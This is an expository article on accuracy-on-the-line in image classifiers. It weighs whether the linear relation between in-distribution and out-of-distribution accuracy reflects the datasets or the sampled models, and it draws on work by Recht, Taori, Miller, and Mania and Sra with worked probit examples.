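# Accuracy-on-the-line: a property of datasets or of the models sampled?

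## What a plot of many models shows, and two ways to read it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label from a fixed list. Researchers train it on labelled pictures. Its in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share it gets right on pictures from the same source that were held back from training. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its score at the same task on pictures from a different source, such as another hospital's scanners, another set of wildlife cameras, or photos that somebody else collected. OOD accuracy is usually lower, and it is the better guide to how a classifier will do in practical use.

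When researchers plot many models by ID and OOD accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line, at least after the axes are rescaled. This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading OOD datasets and found the pattern in most of them. It is much less settled whether the line is a property of the two datasets or of the models that people happened to plot.

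### Building the plot

Each point in the plot is one model, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The two test sets share a list of labels. The plot includes many models, all trained on the ID source, which may differ in architecture (the layout of the network), size, training time or anything else. A model that is equally accurate on both test sets sits on the diagonal, but most sit below it because they are less accurate on the OOD test set.

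Each score has some sampling error. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either way, so two models half a point apart are roughly tied.

This procedure doesn't force the points to fall on a line. Ten models with 90% ID accuracy could have OOD accuracies anywhere from 50% to 90%, and the plot would then show a cloud.

### How the pattern turned up

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found the line while investigating a different question. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they asked whether years of competition on the same test images had produced models tuned to those images and little else. If so, later models should show shrinking gains on new images. The team rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, they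 drew 2,000 new images from the same parent collection. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they gathered 10,000 new photos from the image-hosting site Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check them, as ImageNet's makers had done.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Yet the ranking of the models hardly moved. ResNet-152, a widely used network, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0% on ImageNet and stayed 21st of 67 models. The much weaker AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. Two formulas, in percentages, summarised the plots:

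- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152 the ImageNet formula gives 66.7%, within half a point of the measured score. Both slopes are above 1, so a point gained on the old test set was worth more than a point on the new one. That is the opposite of what tuning to the old images would produce. (A penalty of the same size for every model would have escaped this test, as the team admitted.)

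Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they had good evidence that image selection matters. They assembled three ImageNet test sets from one pool of Flickr candidates. The sets differed in how often Mechanical Turk workers had picked each image as a match for its label. On the set that matched the original pick rates, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. On a set where at least 70% of workers had picked each image, it fell by 3.2 points, and on the most often picked images it rose by 2.1. The models still lay close to a straight line in all three plots.

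### The probit scale, R² and effective robustness

Percentages are a poor scale here. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. A straight line in percentages, if extended far enough, also predicts scores below 0% or above 100%. The ImageNet formula already fits poorly at the low end. It predicts 18.8% for a method from before the neural-network era that scored 35.1% on the old test set, but the method's measured score on the new one was 24.1%.

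The probit scale fixes most of this. It applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale one line fits the whole range of ImageNet models, from 21% to 83% accuracy. Some researchers instead use the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones and behaves similarly.

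An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the fitted line is

probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.4.

| ID accuracy | probit(ID) | Predicted probit(OOD) | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.524 | 0.072 | 52.9% |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.357 | 64.0% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.753 | 77.4% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.080 | 86.0% |

The line is straight when accuracy is plotted in probits, but it curves when accuracy is plotted in percentages. The predicted drop in accuracy shrinks from 17 percentage points at the top of the table to 9 at the bottom.

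The usual measure of how well such a line fits is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. If R² is 1, every model lies exactly on the line.

A good fit also gives a way to judge individual models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defined effective robustness as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy, so a model exactly on the line has an effective robustness of zero. In the invented example, the line predicts 77.4% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy. If the model scores 82%, its effective robustness is about 4.6 points.

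OOD accuracy alone doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses out of distribution. Taori and colleagues imagined one model that scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points from ID to OOD, while the first loses only 5. Measured against the invented line, the first has an effective robustness of about +11 points and the second about −1.4.

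The measure depends on which baseline models are used to fit the line. The 2020 study used 78 of its 204 ImageNet models, which were standard networks trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special attempt at robustness. The study's definition allows the baseline to depend on factors besides ID accuracy, such as architecture. When models have different training data, the measure also depends on which test set counts as ID. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised this problem about captioned-photo models such as CLIP in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*.

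Researchers still make similar corrections for ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, found that larger models had higher OOD accuracy. With the effect of ID accuracy removed, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of models became negative, at −0.358. In that family, then, size seems to raise OOD accuracy only by raising ID accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also corrects for ID accuracy in language models before testing whether models that do well on one OOD test set also do well on another.

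### Two readings of the same line

On one reading, the shift between the two datasets determines the line for any reasonable model. The new pictures are harder, and competent classifiers with the same ID accuracy lose the same amount of accuracy on them. If so, a new architecture will move along the line and almost never off it, and anyone choosing a model for shifted data can take the one with the best ID accuracy.

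The other reading is that the line describes the models people happened to train. The plotted models come from a model population, the set of real or possible models that could have been plotted, and nobody draws from it at random. The neural networks in the 2019 study all came from code already published online, and researchers tend to publish what scores well on the standard test. Recht and colleagues themselves noted that the usual workflow yields a limited class of models, trained with similar algorithms on a fixed training set and required to reach high training accuracy. The convolutional networks (the dominant type at the time) also shared many errors on CIFAR-10. If the plotted models are very similar to each other, the line may be weak evidence of how models built in other ways would perform.

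A toy model from the same 2019 study shows how closely the two readings are tangled. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then averaging over the images gives

probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

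Write this down once for the ID test set (μ₁, σ₁) and once for the OOD test set (μ₂, σ₂), then eliminate s. What is left is a straight line:

probit(OOD) = u × probit(ID) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Harder OOD images lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty among them flattens it. Only properties of the test sets appear in u and v, because the skill s drops out when a single number describes each classifier and all classifiers find the same images hard. Those are assumptions about the model population, so the calculation supports the first reading only if they hold. With two separate skills per classifier, say one for recognising shapes and one for recognising backgrounds, two models could tie on the ID test but score differently on the OOD test. The 2019 team offered the calculation as an illustration and warned against taking it for the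 true explanation.

An ordinary plot can't show whether the line is a property of the datasets or of the models sampled, because it contains one pair of test sets and one collection of models. Suppose every network on it relies equally on grass as a cue for cows. Their accuracies all fall together on photos of cows on beaches, and the points may well form a line. A network trained to ignore grass might land far above that line, but if nobody trained one, the plot looks the same as it would if no such network were possible.

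*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) makes this point mathematically. It shows that similarity among the models and a realistic degree of closeness between the datasets together guarantee a line, though neither does so alone.

Progress therefore requires experiments that vary either the datasets or the models and hold the other fixed. An early example is the three ImageNet test sets, which used the same models and different images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took that design much further by changing only which OOD examples count towards the score. The opposite design keeps both test sets fixed and changes how the models are produced. Clean comparisons of that kind are harder to find in published collections because a new model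 often differs from earlier ones in architecture, training recipe and data all at once.

### Four claims about the line

Arguments over accuracy-on-the-line tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

A plot of many models does not always show a line. Taori and colleagues plotted results on ImageNet-A, a test set made only of images that one particular network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. The plot bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Models below that level score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above it each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The location of the bend depends on which model was used to filter the images, so in this case even the division between the data and the models is not clean.

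How closely models follow the line varies by dataset. For the 78 standard models, R² was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt ImageNet test set), 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, which consists of video frames. The fit is probably weaker on YTBB-Robust because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and its test set is small. R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. If models typically fall 1 point from the line and their OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is about 0.99. If the standard deviation is 2 points instead, R² is about 0.75. Adding a few very weak models to a plot can therefore raise R² without making any prediction more accurate.

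The line moved up and down by about 14 points across the three ImageNet test sets with the same models, so its height clearly depends partly on the data. That doesn't explain why the models fall on a line at all. A mixed answer is quite possible, in which the datasets determine the line's slope and height and the models' similarity keeps them on it.

The strongest claim is that future models must fall on the line. Past models can support this claim but can't prove it, and taken literally it is false. Suppose the model from the invented example with 90% ID and 77.4% OOD accuracy was tested on a task with ten classes. If half of its answers are replaced with random guesses, its ID accuracy drops to 50% and its OOD accuracy to 43.7%, while the line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 34.5%. The model has gained 9 points of effective robustness, even though it is now much less accurate on both datasets.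 Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which compares OOD accuracy before and after a change. Here it is −33.7 points. The claim therefore needs some limit on which models count. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes this mixing trick and limits its own conjecture to models trained on ID data to minimise average error.

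## The view that the line belongs to the pair of datasets

Miller and colleagues conjectured that for a given pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, a single line on the probit scale predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point, regardless of a model's architecture, size or length of training. The line would then be a property of the datasets.

### The evidence from 3,000 models

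Earlier plots consisted almost entirely of convolutional networks, so the line could have arisen because the models were similar. The 2021 testbed was much broader. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, 1,895 of them on CIFAR-10, and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including tests of many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Besides convolutional networks of many designs, they included older methods that work directly from pixel values. Nearest neighbours, for example, gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. On CIFAR-10, these older methods fell on the same line as the networks.

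The study's introduction also lists vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. But the only vision transformer in its model lists is a version of CLIP trained on captioned web images, so it doesn't test the conjecture.

This is a selection of the fits, all on the probit scale and all for models trained only on ID data:

| ID data | OOD test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
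| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-10's labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects | Rendered objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Wildlife photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

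In FMoW-WILDS, models classify land or building use into 62 categories. The ID images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The linear fit was about as good when the team used only results from each model's worst region, usually Africa. In YCB-Objects, models estimate an object's position and orientation instead of classifying it.

An R² of 0.997 is impressive, even though a wide spread of accuracies inflates R². Suppose the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.7 probits, roughly what they would have if they ran evenly from 20% to 95%. The typical miss is then 0.7 × √0.003, or about 0.04 probits, which is about one percentage point near 80% accuracy. But the CIFAR-10.2 test set has only 2,000 images, so sampling error alone gives a score of 80% a standard error of 0.9 points. Differences between models can therefore explain hardly any of the scatter.

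The wildlife result is much weaker, although the team counted it among the linear trends. Measurement noise is probably part of the reason, because the score is an average over species and many species have ten or fewer test photos.

Older theory gives no reason to expect a line. Its standard results limit the difference between ID and OOD accuracy to some measure of distance between the two datasets. If the limit is 20 points, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 70% up. In the plots, however, OOD accuracy is well below ID accuracy yet almost fully predictable from it. The two datasets are the obvious explanation, since every model in a plot shares them. But the models also share training data from the ID source, which could help explain the line too.

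### Three checks on CIFAR-10

The team also varied one thing at a time. For these checks they plotted three kinds of model: ridge regression on pixels (a linear method), a linear classifier on randomly generated image features, and ResNets.

- **Settings:** They changed the penalty on large weights, the number of random features (from 1 to 16,384), and the depth, learning rate, momentum and weight decay of the ResNets.
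- **Training time:** They scored each ResNet after every one of its 350 epochs, or passes through the training data.
- **Amount of data:** They retrained the models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. One caption gives the range as 1% to 80% of the training set, though the smallest subset in the detailed description has 1,000 of the 50,000 images, which is 2%.

Each change moved models up or down the existing line, with an R² of 0.99 in all three checks. The results were much the same on CINIC-10, the foggy images and the satellite images.

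These checks are in one respect stronger evidence than the big scatter plot, because they compare different kinds of model at the same ID accuracy. A ResNet trained on only 1,000 images, or for only a short time, can match the ID accuracy of a linear classifier trained on all 50,000. The two still lose about the same amount of accuracy out of distribution, as the dataset view predicts.

However, the overlap stops at middling accuracies. Only neural networks reach the highest accuracies, so that part of the line is based on networks alone. Also, 350 checkpoints from one training run provide much less evidence than 350 independent models would.

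### A model in which the shift alone sets the slope

The 2019 skill-and-difficulty calculation derived a line from the assumption that a single number describes each classifier. Miller and colleagues derived a line from an explicit but very simple description of the data.

There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution, centred on a vector μ for one class and on −μ for the other, with variance σ² in every direction. The shift changes both the centre and the spread:

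μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α stretches or shrinks the original signal, γ scales the noise, and β sets the size of a push in a random direction Δ, a vector of length 1. A linear classifier has a vector of weights θ, and it predicts the sign of θ·x for an example x. Its ID accuracy follows directly from the normal distribution:

probit(ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).

So a single number does describe a classifier's ID skill in this setting, namely how well its weights line up with μ, relative to the noise. With the shifted centre and spread, the formula becomes

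probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the push. The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and that slope contains nothing about the classifier. The second term is the classifier's distance from the line. In high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, so this distance is small. The theorem puts a bound on it. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

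|probit(OOD) − (α/γ) × probit(ID)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The team's simulation used d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. These values give a line with a slope of 0.7, and classifiers typically fall 0.05 probits from it. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should therefore have an OOD accuracy of 81.5%, give or take 1.3 points. The line in this model depends on high dimension. If d were 1,000, the typical distance would be 0.5 probits, and an OOD accuracy of 65% or 92% would not be unusual for the same classifier.

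The theorem doesn't require the classifiers to be alike. Two classifiers that align equally well with μ can differ in every other direction and make many different mistakes, yet still have almost the same pair of accuracies. This makes the theorem the best theoretical support for the dataset view. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation.

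### What the independence condition rules out

In the theorem's setting, any classifier trained only on ID data is independent of Δ, because the shift's direction is random and the ID data contain no information about it. Pretraining on other data can break this independence. If the extra data come from a broader source, they may contain information about Δ, and the weights may then align slightly with it.

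A very slight lean is enough to put a classifier well above the line. With the simulation's values, a cosine of 0.02 (an angle of about 89 degrees) adds 0.32 probits, which raises the OOD accuracy of the classifier with 90% ID accuracy from 81.5% to 88.7%, about 7 points above the line. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the models trained with each amount of extra data roughly followed their own line. The real pretrained networks they tested were off the usual line on some tasks but not on others.

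A shift chosen to target a particular classifier also breaks the condition. When the team shifted simulated data even slightly against one classifier's weights, the linear trend broke down, most of all for that classifier. ImageNet-A, which keeps only images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, is a rough real-world counterpart.

More worryingly, independence can fail without pretraining or an adversary, because real shifts aren't drawn at random from all directions. A new hospital may differ from the old ones in exactly the stain colours that networks tend to use as a shortcut. The shift then lines up with the weights of some classifiers, even though none of them was trained on the shifted data. Independence therefore depends on how the shift relates to the cues that models use, as well as on how the models were trained.

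In their audit of OOD benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues reached a result compatible with the dataset view. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but mislead on the shifted data. Accuracy-on-the-line disappears under those conditions. They argue that most popular benchmarks show a line because their shifts leave such cues intact or harmless. The line would then result from how people chose the test data, which would also make it much less reassuring.

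### Tissue slides and the missing line

The clearest failure in the 2021 study was on Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. A model classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain tumour. The training set has about 302,000 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the ID test patches come from the same slides. The OOD test patches come from ten slides at another hospital, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Both classes are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

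Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%, and R² was 0.40. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the scatter, because R² was still 0.39 after the team averaged each model's accuracies over ten runs.

A defender of the dataset view can answer that some pairs of datasets produce a line and others don't, which is itself a property of the pair. Some evidence supports this. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so a test set drawn from ten slides may effectively be very small. The team imitated this problem with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. With very few originals the fit was poor, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as their number grew. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less, and two originals per class still gave an R² of 0.89.

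The choice of hospital matters too. In their study of aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues tested 944 models on Camelyon17 data from two hospitals held out of training. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.99 for one hospital and 0.80 for the other (R² values of 0.98 and 0.64). The models were the same, so the difference must come from the test data. (Judging by the number of patches, neither hospital is the one in the 2021 plot.) Even for the first hospital, the ID and OOD rankings agreed less closely than the 0.99 suggests, because the rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the models are, was only 0.81.

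Other results from Miller and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the dataset view. When they stopped each model's training at its best point on held-out ID data, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.77. When they instead varied the colours of the training images at random, to imitate differences between hospitals, R² was again 0.77, and averaging over ten runs brought it to 0.95. The models trained with varied colours all had high ID accuracy, so the trend may not extend to weaker ones. The test sets were the same throughout, so R² is not a property of the pair of datasets alone.

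Some researchers still treat the line as a property of the pair of datasets. *Data Curation Matters*, a 2025 study of tabular data, presents comparing ID and OOD scores across models as a way to understand the shifted data, and uses R² to measure the strength of the pattern. This is reasonable for comparing several shifts with one fixed set of models, but risky if the models also differ between shifts.

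### Noise that matches the data

The best experimental evidence that the shift matters comes from a simpler corruption. When the team added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10's test images, with the same strength in every direction, R² was only 0.44. Their theory suggested a reason. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much. For a linear classifier, noise of variance s² in every direction changes the two accuracies by a factor that depends on the weights:

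(probit(ID) / probit(OOD))² = 1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θ·Σθ).

In the team's simulation for this case, some directions had a variance of 0.5 and others 0.005, and the noise added 0.125 to each. Two classifiers with the same 90% ID accuracy can then differ widely in OOD accuracy. One that uses only high-variance directions, where the noise raises the total variance by a quarter, has 87% OOD accuracy. One that uses only low-variance directions, where the noise makes the variance 26 times as large, has 60%, so no line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy can pass near both.

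If the noise has the same covariance as the data, up to a scale factor, every classifier's probit shrinks by the same proportion and the line should return. The team made such noise for CIFAR-10 and tested the same models on it, and R² rose to 0.93. This is a success for the theory, which predicted the result on real images and for networks far more complicated than linear classifiers.

According to the formula, the result also depends on the models. Unmatched noise scatters the points only if the classifiers rely on high- and low-variance directions in different proportions. If every classifier in the collection used the same mix, the points would form a neat line under either kind of noise. The shift determines which differences between models affect OOD accuracy, but whether those differences are present depends on which models are in the collection.

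The choice of ID test set can also determine whether the pattern appears. An earlier version of iWildCam-WILDS split photos from the same cameras at random between training and ID testing. Cameras often take bursts of shots, so near-copies of training photos ended up in the ID test set. The later version split the photos by date. The correlation was far weaker with the random split, although both versions measured OOD accuracy on cameras absent from training. The team had also changed a few training details but considered the split the main cause.

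A more recent result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) is a software library for cases where data come from several sources and the mix of labels within each source changes. In its experiments, ID accuracy on the worst-served group predicted OOD accuracy on that group poorly, while the size of the shift predicted it well. But the comparison of ID with OOD accuracy uses five runs with different random seeds, and models this similar probably cover too narrow a range of ID accuracy for a line to show.

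### How varied the models were

The 2021 testbed was large, with 1,060 models in each of its main CIFAR-10 plots. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their aggregation study that earlier work typically trained only tens of models per dataset. That fits the testbed's pose and wildlife plots, but not the CIFAR-10 ones.

Its variety was mostly in the learning algorithm. Apart from the pretrained ones, all the models in a plot learned from the same training set. Even the subsets were random samples of it, so they contained the same cues in about the same proportions. If grass goes with cows in 50,000 pictures, it will also go with cows in 1,000 of them. Nearly all the models also had the usual training objective, which is to minimise average error, and this favours any cue that helps on average, whether or not it will survive a shift. (Nearest neighbours minimises nothing, but it copies its labels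 from the same pictures.)

So the testbed is good evidence that architecture, size and training time make little difference to the line on these datasets. It is much weaker evidence about models that rely on different cues, because nothing in the training encouraged the models to use different cues. Miller and colleagues did cite earlier studies in which methods designed for robustness, including training on deliberately altered images, brought no improvement over the standard line on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or the satellite images. Those studies widen the range of models somewhat, but they cover only the methods that people had thought to try.

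There were also signs that a wider collection of models could fit the line less well. The team added a few classical methods to the ImageNet plots, where the line had been fitted to standard networks alone. They fell fairly close to the line on ImageNetV2 and on a test set of sketches. The line predicted these weak models less well on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and the team had no explanation for this.

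The formal definition in the 2021 study assigns the "correlation property" to a pair of distributions together with a family of models, not to the pair alone. Miller and colleagues left open which pairs have the property for models trained in the usual way, and which models satisfy it for a given pair. They thought it plausible that the conjecture extends to all "useful" models trained only on in-distribution data, but they could not satisfactorily define "useful".

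## The view that the line comes from models making the same mistakes

Miller and colleagues could not say which models count as "useful". Mania and Sra's slightly older explanation doesn't need that category. It depends only on whether the same pictures are hard for all the models, not on how the models work or learned. If this is nearly true, and the shift doesn't change too much the share of pictures that some models get right and others get wrong, the models' accuracies must lie close to a line.

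### Nearly ordered models

Imagine two students who sit the same exam. If the weaker one never gets a question right that the stronger one misses, the stronger one dominates. The dominance probability measures how far a pair of models is from this. For models f₁ and f₂, where f₂ has the higher ID accuracy, it is

P(f₁ is right and f₂ is wrong).

Mania and Sra call a set of models "ordered" if this is zero for every pair. All pictures then fit on a single scale of difficulty, and each model is correct on every picture up to some point on that scale. This is a stricter version of the assumption behind the 2019 skill-and-difficulty calculation.

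Real models are much closer to perfectly ordered than they would be by chance. Two models with 76% accuracy and independent errors would have a dominance probability of 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. Mania and Sra measured this probability for every pair among 66 ImageNet models from the 2019 study. It was always below 0.09, was below 0.05 for 76% of the pairs, and fell as the difference in accuracy grew.

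For 30 CIFAR-10 models, all the dominance probabilities were below 0.08 and most were at most 0.04. These low values are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they appear. A model with 96% accuracy misclassifies only 4% of the pictures, so no weaker model can have a dominance probability above 0.04 against it, however differently the two work.

### Closeness on the pictures that divide the models

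The second condition concerns the shift. Take any three models and sort the pictures into eight groups by which of the three get them right. Two of the groups don't matter here. If pictures that all three get right become rarer, for example, all three accuracies fall by the same amount, and the points stay as straight or as crooked as before. For each of the other six groups, let p be its share of the ID data and q its share of the OOD data. The two datasets are close if, for every such group,

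(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ limit the proportional change, while ν₁ and ν₂ allow a small additional absolute change. Two datasets can look very different and still satisfy the condition, because it restricts only how often certain combinations of right and wrong answers occur.

The 66 models give 274,560 groups to compare between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. All of them satisfy the condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. A group that makes up 10% of ImageNet can therefore make up between 6.4% and 14.6% of ImageNetV2. For 95% of the groups, the condition holds with tighter limits of δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.005.

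### How the two conditions produce a line

Suppose three models are ordered, with the middle one more accurate than the weakest by a and the strongest more accurate than the middle one by b. They differ on only two groups of pictures, those that only the weakest model misses (share a) and those that only the strongest gets right (share b). If the order holds after the shift and these shares become a′ and b′, the line from the weakest model's point to the middle one's has slope a′/a, and the line from the middle one's to the strongest's has slope b′/b. If we ignore the small ν terms, closeness keeps both slopes between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂. The slopes therefore differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂, so the middle point can't be far from the line through the outer two.

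Proposition 1 of Mania and Sra makes this exact. If r is the vertical distance of the middle point from that line, then

r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) × ab/(a + b) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(a, b)/(a + b)) × ν₂.

For accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the ImageNet limits, the three terms are 0.0345, 0.008 and 0.012, so the middle model can be at most about 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points, off the line. The largest miss is half as big if the line is drawn between the points instead of through the outer two.

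### When only one condition holds

Now keep the same accuracies and the same limits on the shift, but let the three models err independently. Mania and Sra constructed this example:

| Models that are right | Share of ID data | Share of OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weakest | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Only the middle one | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Only the strongest | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| Weakest and middle | 0.084 | 0.053 |
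| Weakest and strongest | 0.144 | 0.200 |
| Middle and strongest | 0.224 | 0.150 |
| All three | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Among the first six groups, all those that the middle model gets right have shrunk, and all those it gets wrong have grown. No group has changed by more than the limits allow. The OOD accuracies are now 0.646, 0.573 and 0.826, so the middle model has become the worst of the three. The line through the other two predicts 0.736 for it, which is too high by 0.163, about three times the largest error possible with ordered models.

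The difference comes from how many pictures the models disagree about. Independent models with these accuracies disagree about 64% of the ID pictures, while ordered models disagree about only 20%, so the same proportional changes can have a much smaller effect on the ordered models. The dominance probabilities in the example range from 0.12 to 0.18, and the largest is twice the ceiling for the 66 real models.

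Perfect ordering isn't enough to produce a line either. In another example, the models again have ID accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and are perfectly ordered on both datasets. But the pictures that only the weakest model misses go from 10% of the data ID to 40% OOD, and there are no longer any that only the strongest gets right. The OOD accuracies are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which puts the middle model 0.2 above the line through the other two.

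Mania and Sra chose the numbers in both examples to put one model well off the line. Their argument doesn't imply that dissimilar models must leave the line, and under the Gaussian theorem in the previous section they stay on it. Low dominance probability and closeness are sufficient conditions for models to fall on a line. Mania and Sra left open whether models in practice ever do so without them.

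### How much of the real line this explains

Real models are only nearly ordered, so Mania and Sra searched numerically for the largest possible deviation from the line. With dominance probabilities of at most 0.05 and the full ImageNet limits, a model with 70% accuracy could be as much as 8.4 points off the line through models with 60% and 80% accuracy, or 4.2 points off the best-placed line. With the tighter limits that cover 95% of the groups, the deviation from the best-placed line is at most about 2.3 points.

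The 66 real models fall closer to a line than the theory guarantees. They are within 4.4 points of a straight line in plain percentages (R² = 0.988) and within 1 point on the probit scale (R² = 0.998). The theory therefore explains a rough line, but not the precision that made the pattern famous. Mania and Sra suspected that the probit fit might be a coincidence, because the edge of the region their bounds allow follows a similar curve. They also found that two straight segments fit the plain percentages almost as well (R² = 0.997). In the Gaussian theorem, by contrast, the probit scale follows from the distribution of the data.

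The guarantee also weakens as the range of accuracies grows. For a whole ordered set, the largest miss from the best line is at most

(25/64) × (range of ID accuracies) × (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 × max(ν₁, ν₂).

The ImageNet models range from 21% to 83% accuracy, which gives a bound of about 11 points. The bound is looser on CIFAR-10, where covering every group requires a δ₂ of 1.7. For three ordered models 10 points apart, that gives 13.5 points. Mania and Sra pointed out that only rare groups, making up at most 3% of the CIFAR-10 data, need a value this large, and that the argument still holds under some violations. Even so, the theory gives only a weak guarantee for CIFAR-10, although the linear fit there is excellent.

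### Closeness depends on the models

Both conditions depend on the models. The groups of pictures that define closeness come from the models' right and wrong answers, so a new model creates new groups and can break the closeness condition without any change to the data.

This happened in the study itself, where Mania and Sra left out one of the 67 ImageNet models in the 2019 collection. The model was one of three Fisher vector models, a kind of classifier from before the neural-network era. Adding it back creates 12,870 new groups, of which 666 fall outside the limits. Mania and Sra excluded it because it would make ImageNet and ImageNetV2 look far apart, and they couldn't explain why its groups changed so much. Oddly, its dominance probabilities are unremarkable, and all 67 models still fall close to a line.

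A model could therefore leave the line either by breaking closeness or by making different mistakes from the rest. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP, which departs from the ImageNetV2 line, makes different mistakes. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues tested this in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). They added four models to the ImageNet collection: a zero-shot CLIP, a CLIP fitted to ImageNet, and two copies of BiT, a network pretrained on a large Google dataset. One BiT copy came from the middle of fine-tuning, when its effective robustness was highest, and the other from the end.

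The closeness assumption held, with 99.8% of the groups inside the limits, but the ordering assumption failed. The zero-shot CLIP and the partly fine-tuned BiT, both well above the line, had higher dominance probabilities than any of the standard models. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, yet BiT got 10% of these right and CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern in the 237 images BiT got right. They concluded that the scale of difficulty for such models differs from that for the standard ones.

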